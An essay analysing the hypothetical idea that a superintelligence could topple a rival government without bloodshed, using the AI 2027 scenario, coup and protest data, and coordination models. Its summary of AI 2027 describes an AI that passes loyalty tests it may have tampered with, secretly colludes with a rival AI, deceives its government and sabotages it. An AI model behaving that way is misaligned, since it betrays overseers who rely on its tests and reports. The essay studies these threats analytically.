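# Bloodless regime change by superintelligence, and what it would mean for the stability of power

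## The claim and where it comes from

Bloodless regime change by superintelligence is a hypothetical use of artificial intelligence in which whoever controls a system far more capable than any human directs it to bring down a rival government without killing anyone. Nobody has built such a system. Writers on AI and international security discuss the idea mainly because expecting it could change how states behave. A government might be tempted to remove a rival if it could do so with little loss, and the rival might start a war first if it expected this.

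Scott Alexander (2025) makes the argument in a few paragraphs of *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had just helped write the forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), but he says the opinions in the post are his own and not necessarily his co-authors'. He starts by supposing that America has nuclear weapons and will use them, while Russia has none. America then wins every conflict. If Russia learns a year ahead that America is about to get the bomb, it can surrender or try something desperate against the American programme. If America already has the bomb and knows that Russia will get it next year, it can strike now and win, or wait and live through a Cold War. Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. He writes that America held back because "we weren't psychos", but he thinks the logic was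 sound.

He thinks superintelligence would give its owner the same kind of advantage, except that "maybe you can use it to cause a bloodless regime change", so you would no longer have to be a psycho to use it. The state that gets it first therefore has a strong incentive to use it right away, and the state on course to get it second has a strong incentive to intervene before that happens. In his example, America is three months ahead of China, and Chinese leaders have to choose between giving up and something like military strikes on American data centres. The best case he can see is that everybody foresees this and makes a deal. He leaves it to the reader to decide how likely that is.

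### Three claims in one

The passage runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Feasibility: a superintelligence could bring down the government of a major power without bloodshed.
2. Temptation: because the act would cost so few lives, a state able to do it probably would.
3. Prevention: a rival that sees this coming will act before the other state is ready.

Alexander says only that bloodless regime change is "maybe" feasible and doesn't explain how it would happen, though elsewhere in the post he weakly predicts that AI will become more persuasive than any human.

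The word "bloodless" does its work in the temptation claim. In his nuclear story the killing is what held America back, so if you take the killing away, that restraint goes too. But it was never the only one. Put roughly, a state gains from acting when

$$pW + (1-p)F - c > S$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $W$ is the value of a world without the rival government, $F$ is the value of a failed attempt, $c$ is the cost of the act itself in lives and conscience, and $S$ is the value of doing nothing and letting the rival catch up. Bloodlessness shrinks $c$. It leaves $p$ and $F$ where they were, and against a rival with nuclear weapons $F$ could be very bad indeed.

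The prevention claim depends on what leaders believe. If leaders in Beijing think Washington will soon be able to unseat them, they have a reason to act even if they are wrong, so the prevention claim could be true even if the feasibility claim is false. It also doesn't depend on the regime change being bloodless. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a nation on the cusp of superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage rather than cede power, and that holds however the nation means to use the system. The prevention claim is in some tension with the temptation claim, because pursuing the advantage is no longer low-risk if the rival is likely to hit back early.

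The nuclear comparison is open to doubt. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that experts and officials regularly draw it, and asks how appropriate it is. One doubt is historical. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), one participant suggested that America could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few atom bombs and quickly making more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that the bombers might not have got through, and that the loss of a few cities would probably have sent Stalin's army across the rest of Europe. These are forum comments, not the work of historians, but the objection seems fair, because having a weapon the other side lacks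 does not guarantee victory in every conflict.

### What the words mean

*Superintelligence* here means an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, including politics and strategy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the term similarly, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Political skill matters here because a system that was brilliant only at physics and programming would be less obviously useful for removing a government.

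The *holder* is the person, group or government whose orders the superintelligence follows. The term applies only if the system follows orders, which many AI researchers doubt. The *leading state* is the one people expect to get superintelligence first, and the *trailing state* is the rival they expect to get it later.

*Regime change* is the replacement of both the people who govern a state and the rules they govern by. It differs from a change of leader or policy. If the Politburo forced out China's General Secretary and picked another, the Communist Party would still rule. It would also still rule if it signed a treaty under pressure to close its AI programme. China's regime would change only if the Party lost its monopoly on power and other people governed under different rules. Evidence that an AI system could swing an election or frighten a cabinet into a treaty therefore wouldn't show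 that it could end one-party rule in a country with a loyal army.

*Bloodless* means that the taking of power itself causes no deaths, or almost none. The term applies regardless of consent, legality, or what happens afterwards. A bloodless takeover can also involve threats, for example if a cabinet resigns because armed drones are hovering outside the window.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its owner to get the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position. Bostrom, whose term it is, sets the threshold at "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Russia and the United States can each destroy the other today, but neither dominates. Alexander's argument requires both a decisive advantage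 and a way to use it without bloodshed. A state could have the advantage but be able to use it only by killing millions. It could also be able to topple one badly defended government without being close to dominating the rest.

### How the Chinese government falls in *AI 2027*

The scenario that Alexander's post comments on contains a detailed story of such an overthrow. Kokotajlo and colleagues follow two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, through the development of superintelligence to two alternative endings. They wrote the "race" ending first, and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which includes the overthrow.

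By December 2027 in this ending, the American government has pooled much of the country's computing power in OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. Chinese leaders fear they will never catch up. They want both countries to slow down and are considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats debate several kinds of agreement but don't reach one.

In February 2028 OpenBrain's leaders and the President ask the company's newest model, Safer-3, what to do next. It replies that America can hold back and let China overtake it, make a deal, or race ahead until it can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". Safer-3 warns that if America races ahead, China might realise what is happening and go to war, possibly nuclear war, and that China is already making vague threats to do so. After consulting advisers and the committee that oversees the project,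 the President chooses to race. The reasoning is that China might not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear.

Safer-4, the first true superintelligence, arrives in April. By June its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is advising the government in Beijing and working inside the military. It has been given these roles because it produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy, but it has its own goals and doesn't care about China. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that the system is probably disloyal and offer a set of tests to prove it. The Chinese run the tests in their own data centres and find no sign of disloyalty. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security in those data centres, implying that it could have tampered with the results, and the conversation ends there.

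In July DeepCent-2 secretly makes Safer-4 an offer. They agree to divide the resources of outer space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American masters. In exchange for "an extra few percent", DeepCent-2 is willing to let America overthrow the Chinese state. Because neither system trusts the other, they agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the bargain, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. To the public this looks like a peace treaty with unusually good verification. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty, which is generous to both countries. Both governments sign it and begin replacing their chips.

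The overthrow takes up a few sentences. Around 2030, surprisingly widespread pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. The protests turn into a "magnificently orchestrated, bloodless, and drone-assisted coup", which the superintelligences on both sides have been planning for years, and democratic elections follow. Similar events play out in other countries. Eventually, countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is under "obvious US control".

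The Party falls in the scenario because its own AI betrays it. Before the secret bargain, the American systems have a large lead in computing power and hundreds of thousands of AI agents to deploy. They slow Chinese AI progress by 40 percent but don't come close to overthrowing the government. The overthrow depends on China building a superintelligence, failing to make it loyal and trusting it with the army anyway, and on that system preferring a deal with the Americans. The scenario doesn't explain how Safer-4 would bring down a government that had kept AI out of its army, police and intelligence services, or one whose AI was loyal.

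It also doesn't fully fit Alexander's argument, even though he co-wrote the scenario. The holder of the advantage waits about two years after the bargain before staging the coup. And China, despite its threats, never launches a preventive strike, because the treaty has deceived its leaders into believing the danger is over.

The word "coup" ordinarily means an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state, usually with help from part of the security forces. The scenario doesn't name any such people. It also leaves out the details a reader would most want, such as who takes over the ministries and what the soldiers do when the drones appear.

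The web edition of *AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* still calls much of the result guesswork and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially beyond 2026, so the coup, set in 2030, falls in the least supported part of the story. The scenario shows that some well-informed people thought hard about the matter and found such a coup plausible, but it offers little further evidence that one is feasible.

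### Earlier statements

Most parts of Alexander's argument were in print before he combined them. Bostrom devoted a chapter to decisive strategic advantage in 2014. He argued that a superintelligence with such an advantage could form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. In this account, the machine itself can take over, which affects the temptation claim. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom holds that many of the factors that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage don't apply to artificial systems. One is people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. If a human government holds the advantage, as in Alexander's version, that reluctance remains.

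Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to states in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of a book-length series he released that June after leaving OpenAI. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War, where a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a rival's nuclear weapons, and that a few months might suffice if AI improves quickly enough.

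This is still a war, though a very lopsided one. Aschenbrenner puts the Iraqi dead at 20,000 to 50,000, and when he writes of obliterating a rival's military power without significant casualties, he means casualties on the winning side. He comes closest to a bloodless victory with the threat of drone swarms that could kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families. If the leaders gave in, nobody would die. His view of arms control also supports the prevention claim. He thinks any agreement near the arrival of superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side could easily break out of it and would fear that the other was about to.

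In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a milder version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, use it to build military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to every country that supports the coalition. It would mostly ask its adversaries to change their policies, and they would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the end of the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner also refers to 1991, but for the war in Iraq.

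Amodei's essay discusses regime change separately, as the work of citizens in autocracies. He mentions Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a population. Amodei imagines everyone carrying a superhumanly effective AI version of Popović that dictators are powerless to block. It would help dissidents, but they would do the overthrowing themselves, and he expects a long fight with no assurance of victory. That is much slower than anything Alexander's argument requires. Amodei has since written a gloomier sequel. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he finds it deeply unclear in the sequel whether our political systems are mature enough to wield such power.

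A month after *AI 2027* appeared, Barnett and Scher (2025) still treated the bloodless route as an open question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence soon. One of the roughly 400 research questions in their agenda is how to attain a decisive strategic advantage and act on it without violence. Their examples are demonstrations of capability, credible guarantees to share benefits or not to attack, convincing other states that AI might escape human control, and very strong defensive technology. Each of these would get an existing government to change course or make its weapons less effective, but would leave it in office.

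A related question, closer to regime change, is whether disinformation, propaganda and persuasion could secure the advantage without physical attacks, cyberattacks or economic pressure. Barnett and Scher don't answer it. They advise against the whole strategy because an AI system powerful enough to deliver such an advantage will likely have goals of its own, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

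## How governments have fallen without bloodshed

Nobody has yet overthrown a government with AI, so the closest evidence comes from past coups and mass protests, some of them backed by foreign spies or foreign money. Political scientists have counted these attempts and worked out their success rate, which gives a rough idea of what a superintelligence would have to improve on.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) is the standard count of coups. The standard dataset on mass protest is the one that Erica Chenoweth of Harvard began with Maria Stephan and updated in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) catalogues America's Cold War attempts to replace foreign governments, and Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) review the book in *Roundtable 13-3*. The political scientist Dov Levin has done similar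 work on foreign interference in elections.

| Route | Source | Period | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Plotters hold power for at least seven days | 227 of 457 attempts (49.7%) |
| Nonviolent mass campaign | Chenoweth | 1900–2019 | Government falls, or territory wins independence, because of the campaign and within a year of its peak | About 51% of finished campaigns |
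| Covert American operation | O'Rourke, in Rovner and colleagues | 1947–1989 | Targeted leader loses office | 39% of 64 operations |
| Election interference by Washington or Moscow | Levin | 1946–2000 | None; he estimates votes gained | 117 interventions, worth about 3 percentage points on average |

None of these is a test of bloodless regime change. A coup can pass the seven-day test even if it only replaces one general with another, or if it kills hundreds of people.

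### Coups

Powell and Thyne use the ordinary definition of a coup but count only overt attempts to unseat the chief executive. Foreigners may help but can't be the main actors. The dataset includes the Iranian coup of 1953 because Iranians overthrew the prime minister, although it probably wouldn't have happened without the CIA. It excludes the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the Tanzanian army drove him out. The success rate of about one half therefore applies only to coups carried out mainly by insiders, and a foreign government with a superintelligence would have to recruit insiders before the rate applied to its attempt.

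Powell and Thyne remark that most coup attempts are bloodless, though the majority is slim. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood*, collected data on deaths in 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half killed someone. A coup can fail without a shot or succeed after a gun battle, so the bloodless attempts were not necessarily the successful ones. Still, plotters who meet no resistance probably tend both to win and to kill nobody.

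De Bruin also found that coups against civilian dictatorships are more violent than coups against military regimes. She argues that generals in power can better judge whether a coup will succeed and tend to fare better after losing office, so they have less reason to fight to the end. Coups led by senior officers are also less violent than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. China, the target in most versions of the superintelligence argument, is a civilian dictatorship, so it belongs to the group where coups are more violent.

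According to a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, coup plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move any troops in public view. They "simply announce that they have taken power". A superintelligence would probably be best at this kind of coup, since the work consists of finding out who is disaffected and getting them to agree on a plan without the government noticing.

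Many rulers guard against this danger by keeping presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's chain of command. Coups against such rulers succeed less often, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, an interview about De Bruin's book. But dividing the forces also makes a failed coup more dangerous. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016), De Bruin writes that about 25 percent of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, and argues that escalation is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power. In the earlier inequality, $F$, the value of a failed attempt, can therefore be very low even when no foreign army gets involved.

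The success rate also varies widely by period. Twelve of the 18 attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Using another dataset in 2017, Pew Research Center found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had succeeded. Coups have since become common again in Africa. ADF, a magazine on African security, counts 11 countries there with military takeovers since 2020. Few of the places in these datasets resemble a great power. Of the 457 attempts Powell and Thyne recorded, more than two thirds took place in Africa and the Americas. Only 12 took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded.

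### Mass protest

Chenoweth calls a campaign nonviolent if its participants rely overwhelmingly on unarmed methods such as strikes and demonstrations, whatever the government does to them. Most governments respond with brute force, and about 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns also had a violent fringe. So the share of nonviolent campaigns that won without anyone dying must be below 51 percent, probably well below.

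The best-known figures come from the first version of the data. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference largely to defections, arguing that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, are harder to portray as a threat, and are more likely to win over the government's supporters and neutralise its security forces.

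According to Chenoweth, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 percent, compared with 8 percent for violent campaigns. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that since 2010, governments have defeated about 90 percent of the movements that specifically demand democracy.

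Chenoweth attributes most of the decline to the movements themselves. Their average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. They rely on marches more than on strikes, and they organise on social media, which gathers crowds quickly but leaves little organisation behind and makes surveillance easier. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth thinks this explains less. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, gives more weight to what governments can now do, and cites Iran's recent protests as an example of how hard it is to topple an entrenched regime. He also notes that youth-led protests have recently brought down governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar.

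The last of these shows how much the categories overlap, because protest created the opening for a military takeover. The Standard reports that the army removed Madagascar's president in October 2025 after weeks of protest, and that a colonel took his place.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the original study and concluded that some results were misreported and that others disappear under modest changes to the statistical model. They argue that the data give no clear basis for calling nonviolence much more effective than violence, but they don't claim that it backfires. This does little to weaken the superintelligence argument, which doesn't depend on that comparison. However, they also find the results sensitive to omitted variables, and that problem does apply to the argument. An obvious candidate for such a variable is how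 unstable the regime already was before the protests began.

### Foreign plots and foreign money

O'Rourke's data come closest to the situation Alexander describes because they cover one state's attempts to bring down another's government. Rovner and colleagues report that she found 64 covert and six overt American attempts between 1947 and 1989. The covert attempts, which included support for coups, dissidents and favoured parties in elections, replaced the targeted leader in 39 percent of cases, or about 25 times. They were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democratic and American allies. Most of the operations did not stay secret, according to War on the Rocks (2019).

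The 39 percent success rate may overstate the chance of success in harder cases. O'Rourke argues that America attempted regime change only when it had a lasting disagreement with the other government and there was a plausible domestic alternative to replace it, so the CIA was already selective about its targets.

*Stay Out of the Regime Change Business* (Denison 2020) points out that many of the successes kept a friendly government in place. In Italy and France, the CIA helped existing, popular parties to beat the communists. It failed in Albania, a closed and hostile communist state. In 1949, the last year of America's nuclear monopoly, the CIA began broadcasting propaganda to Albanians and training exiles to infiltrate the country and start an uprising. The broadcasts began at four in the afternoon, but the government didn't switch on the electricity until six. Soviet intelligence found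 out where the exiles would land, and Albanian forces captured or killed them. Some of the exiles had collaborated with the Italian and German occupiers during the war, so they had little hope of popular support.

A superintelligence would presumably have got the broadcasting hours right, and it might have kept the landing sites secret. It's much less clear whether it could have supplied an opposition that Albanians wanted. Denison thinks the operation would have failed even without the Soviet leak, because people don't rise up for an alternative they dislike as much as they dislike the government.

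Interfering in an election is a gentler method and needs no uprising. Levin counted 117 attempts by America and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's national elections between 1946 and 2000, or about one in nine of the competitive elections in that period. America made 81 of them. He estimates that such help raised the favoured side's vote by about three percentage points on average, which is enough to decide a close race. But this method works only where votes decide who governs. It would not work against the Chinese Communist Party, though a Chinese holder of superintelligence could use it to seek a friendlier government in a democracy. Even then, the result would normally be only a change of leader.

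### Leipzig, Lisbon and Moscow

Three well-documented cases show the moment when an armed government lost without a fight. Success rates explain little about how this happens.

On the evening of 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past thousands of police, soldiers and party militiamen. Many feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Helmut Hackenberg, the city's acting party chief, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, and asked what to do. Krenz said he would call back. With the crowd approaching and no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg told the security forces to hold back unless someone attacked them. By the time Krenz called to approve the decision, the march had passed peacefully.

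The march showed that people could defy the government and go home safely, and the crowds grew. Nine days after the march, the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker. On 9 November border officers in Berlin, facing another crowd and again without clear orders, opened the gates in the Wall. Free elections followed in March 1990, and in October the state ceased to exist. The regime change was complete and very nearly bloodless, but it also depended on the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who decided to keep the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in East Germany in their barracks.

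In Portugal, on 25 April 1974, a movement of mostly junior officers, worn out by 13 years of colonial war in Africa, sent troops into Lisbon to end a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades. Captain Salgueiro Maia's rebel column took up position by the ministries on the waterfront. A brigadier loyal to the government confronted it with heavier tanks and ordered his men to fire. When a junior officer refused, the brigadier arrested him and gave the order to a tank crew, who also refused. That evening the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, surrendered in the barracks where he had taken refuge. Free elections followed a year later.

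The Portuguese revolution, remembered for the carnations that soldiers put in their rifles, was almost bloodless, but the political police fired from their headquarters into a crowd and killed four people. Unlike the soldiers, who could expect a new government to welcome them, the police had good reason to fear it.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though its leaders, on paper, commanded almost every armed man in the country. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow on 19 August. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who reached the Russian parliament building and called on people to resist. Some tank crews went over to him on the first day. On the second night the plotters planned to storm the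 building, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused and several army commanders stalled. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The defence minister pulled his troops out the next day.

Powell and Thyne code the August 1991 Soviet coup as failed because the plotters kept Gorbachev from power for only three days. Yet within months the Communist Party had lost power and the Soviet Union had broken up, which the plotters had acted to prevent. This should discourage anyone hoping to direct such an upheaval from outside, because even the heads of the security services misjudged what their own men would do.

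### Removing Maduro

A coup against a dictator may replace the leaders but leave the regime as it was. *Are coups good for democracy*, by Derpanopoulos and colleagues, gives Nigeria's coup of 1975 as an example. When a coup does change the regime, the result is more often another dictatorship than a democracy.

In 2020 a small armed expedition tried to overthrow Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Venezuelan forces captured two American mercenaries who had taken part. On 3 January 2026 the American government removed him itself. Its aircraft struck targets in and around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife and flew them to New York to stand trial. No Americans died. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people were killed, and Cuba said the dead included 32 of its personnel serving in the country.

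Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. The ministers of defence and the interior kept their posts in the weeks that followed, and Washington chose to deal with Rodríguez's government instead of putting the opposition in power. The most powerful military in the world was acting close to home against a state with no nuclear weapons, yet dozens of people died and the operation removed only Maduro, not his regime.

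It may still have served American purposes. A government whose president has disappeared overnight has strong reasons to cooperate, and a holder of superintelligence might likewise settle for frightened successors. If so, the temptation Alexander describes could remain even if full regime change proved too hard. But the old rulers would still have the army, so the holder would depend on keeping them frightened.

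### Why the success rates mislead

In all three European cases the government had enough weapons to win. It lost because the people who would have had to use them refused or waited, and in Portugal many had already joined the other side. They were facing compatriots, and most could expect a tolerable life under whoever came next. A foreign power would find both conditions hard to reproduce. Soldiers who wouldn't shoot a neighbour might well shoot at what they took to be an invasion, and a government that could show that a foreign power was behind the protests would have a better chance of keeping them loyal. Chenoweth finds that whether nonviolent campaigns succeed has depended much more on mass participation and defections than on what foreign governments did.

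The datasets are also selective, because plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death and so tend to act only when they expect to win. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes this point and counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year). About half succeeded, but there was an attempt in only about 4 percent of country-years.

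Suppose, purely for illustration, that a coup would succeed half the time in those 4 percent of country-years and 5 percent of the time in the rest, when nobody dared to try. A coup launched in a country and year picked at random would then succeed with probability

$$0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.05 \approx 0.07$$

The 5 percent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure because the attempts that would reveal it never took place. But the direction of the error is fairly clear, because an outsider who must act against a particular government by a particular date, before a rival's superintelligence arrives, can't wait for good odds as ordinary plotters do.

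Counting abandoned plots also lowers the success rate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them, and even the lower figure leaves out plots that nobody discovered.

Chenoweth rejects the idea that nonviolent campaigns win mainly against weak regimes. These campaigns outperform violent ones even after researchers account for the type of regime, its use of repression and its military strength. Observers also tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen. East Germany under Honecker, Chile under Augusto Pinochet and Egypt under Hosni Mubarak all looked stable beforehand. This is a good objection to explaining every collapse by a weakness nobody had mentioned. But measures of military strength don't capture loyalty,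 because it is very hard to observe whether soldiers are willing to fire until someone gives the order. The regimes that fell may have been strong in everything the researchers could measure and still have lost because their soldiers were not loyal enough.

If apparently strong governments sometimes rest on loyalty that would fail under pressure, a superintelligence able to detect this could choose when to act better than any human plotter. It might even create the conditions for success. The historical record can't rule that out, since no past plotter had such a tool. But it contains no example of an outside power bloodlessly bringing down a strong, hostile government whose own forces were willing to fight for it.

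## Why regimes fall suddenly: the models of coordination

A government can't arrest or shoot everyone, so it relies on officials, soldiers and ordinary people who obey partly because they expect everyone else to obey. If enough of them start to expect the opposite, obeying becomes the risky choice, and the government can collapse while its army is still intact. Economists and political scientists have modelled this process mathematically. Changing what people expect of one another, the mechanism in these models, is probably the most plausible way for a superintelligence to bring down a government without killing anyone.

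### Kuran's ten people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group they would have to see join first. Someone with a threshold of 0 percent will riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 100 percent will never join.

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions take people by surprise, first in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) and then, after communism fell in Eastern Europe, in *Now out of Never* (1991). The later article has a small example. Ten people have these thresholds, in percent:

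$$0,\ 20,\ 20,\ 30,\ 40,\ 50,\ 60,\ 70,\ 80,\ 100$$

The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 percent of the population is on the street. Everyone else will join only if at least 20 percent are already protesting, so the protest stops there. Suppose a small event, perhaps a quarrel with an official, lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. She joins, which makes 20 percent. That is enough for the third person, who makes it 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten people are protesting, even though only one person's threshold changed.

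The result is fragile. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same quarrel would have produced a protest of two people. The average thresholds in the two societies are almost the same (47 and 48), and before the quarrel an observer would have seen one protester in each. Predicting whether a small push will topple a government therefore requires knowing how thresholds are distributed, not just the average level of discontent.

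People also hide their thresholds. Kuran calls this preference falsification: people who dislike the government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak. In his model each person has a private preference $x$ between 0 (entirely for the government) and 1 (entirely for the opposition), and must side with one or the other in public. They side with the opposition if

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x)$$

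where $S$ is the share of society they expect to support the opposition, $F$ and $f$ are the social rewards for standing with the opposition and the government, and $N$ is the satisfaction of being honest. The rewards of each side grow with its support. So as $S$ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, and the person's threshold is the value of $S$ at which the two are equal. Nobody in the model protests in order to change the outcome, because each person's influence is too small to matter.

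This helps explain why the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure 16 months before he fled. Kuran also gives a lieutenant stationed in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region, so anyone trying to start a cascade would do better to concentrate on people like the lieutenant. He describes the leaders of revolutions as people with an exceptional ability to detect a regime's vulnerability and help expose it. A hostile superintelligence would be used for much the same purpose.

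The simplest form of the model doesn't fit the Egyptian protests of 2011. It predicts that the people who most dislike the government will move first, but moderates began those protests, and the Muslim Brotherhood, one of Hosni Mubarak's oldest opponents, joined late. Known opponents may have more to lose from a failed protest. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turns Kuran's theory into a computer simulation. The simulation reproduces rare but sweeping cascades, but only after "reasonable but crucial refinements" to the theory, which Kuran had left incompletely specified.

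### The global game of regime change

Kuran's ten people can watch the crowd grow before they decide, but soldiers and protesters often have to decide before they know what others will do. Economists study this with global games, in which people must coordinate while each has slightly different private information about the situation. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied these games to currency crises in the 1990s, and *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) presents a version that also covers revolutions.

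A government of strength $\theta$ falls if the share of the population that attacks it is at least $\theta$. An attacker loses $c$, a number between 0 and 1, either way, and gains 1 if the government falls. An attacker therefore nets $1-c$ after a success and $-c$ after a failure, while anyone who stays at home gets 0. So a person should attack if they think the probability that the government will fall is at least $c$.

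Suppose first that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value. Then there are two equilibria: one in which everyone expects the others to attack, so they all attack and the government falls, and one in which everyone expects the others to stay at home, so they all do and it survives. Whether the government falls can therefore depend only on expectations, even if its strength and its citizens' unhappiness are unchanged.

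Now suppose that nobody knows $\theta$ exactly. Each person gets a private signal equal to $\theta$ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Before getting their signals, people regard every value of $\theta$ as equally likely (a flat prior). People with low signals think the government is weak, so they attack if their signal is below some cut-off $x^*$. The government then falls if its strength is below some threshold $\theta^*$. Two conditions determine $\theta^*$.

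At the borderline, the share of people who attack is exactly enough. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this means

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x^*-\theta^*}{\sigma}\right)=\theta^*$$

A person whose signal is exactly $x^*$ must also be indifferent, so they must think the government will fall with probability exactly $c$:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^*-x^*}{\sigma}\right)=c$$

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the left side of the second equation is 1 minus the left side of the first. Therefore $1-\theta^*=c$, or

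$$\theta^*=1-c$$

Intuitively, the borderline person does not know how pessimistic their signal is compared with other people's, so they consider every turnout from nobody to everybody equally likely. They therefore put the chance that turnout reaches $\theta^*$ at $1-\theta^*$.

When $c$ is 0.6, governments weaker than 0.4 fall, and cutting $c$ to 0.3 raises that threshold to 0.7. A government of strength 0.5 falls if half the population attacks. With $\sigma$ at 0.05, about 1 percent of people attack it when $c$ is 0.6. If $c$ drops to 0.3, nearly everyone attacks, even though the government is as strong as before and nobody likes it any less.

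That sounds easy, but $c$ is harder to move than it looks. It is really a ratio. If $L$ is what a person loses by joining an attempt that fails, and $G$ is what they gain by joining one that succeeds, both compared with staying out, then rescaling the payoffs gives

$$c=\frac{L}{L+G}$$

With $L=3$ and $G=2$, $c$ is 0.6. To lower it to 0.3, a plotter would have to cut the expected loss by more than two thirds or multiply the gain by 3.5.

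Expectations about the government's strength matter too. In the full model of Angeletos and colleagues, people start with a shared estimate of $\theta$ before they get private signals. Suppose $c$ is 0.5, private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shared estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The borderline strength is then 0.5. If bad news about the government lowers the shared estimate to 0.4, solving their equations gives a borderline of about 0.66. The borderline moves further than the estimate because each person knows that everyone else has heard the same news.

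If the shared information becomes precise enough relative to the private signals, both equilibria return, and almost anything that everyone notices at once could tip people from one to the other. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) claims that the outcome of a revolt depends on how information reaches people, not on how aggrieved they are. On this view, a million people who each hold the same grievance separately are not yet a movement. The claim seems overstated, since people without a grievance would have no reason to attack, but grievance alone doesn't decide the outcome in any of these models.

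### Soldiers and the fear of picking the loser

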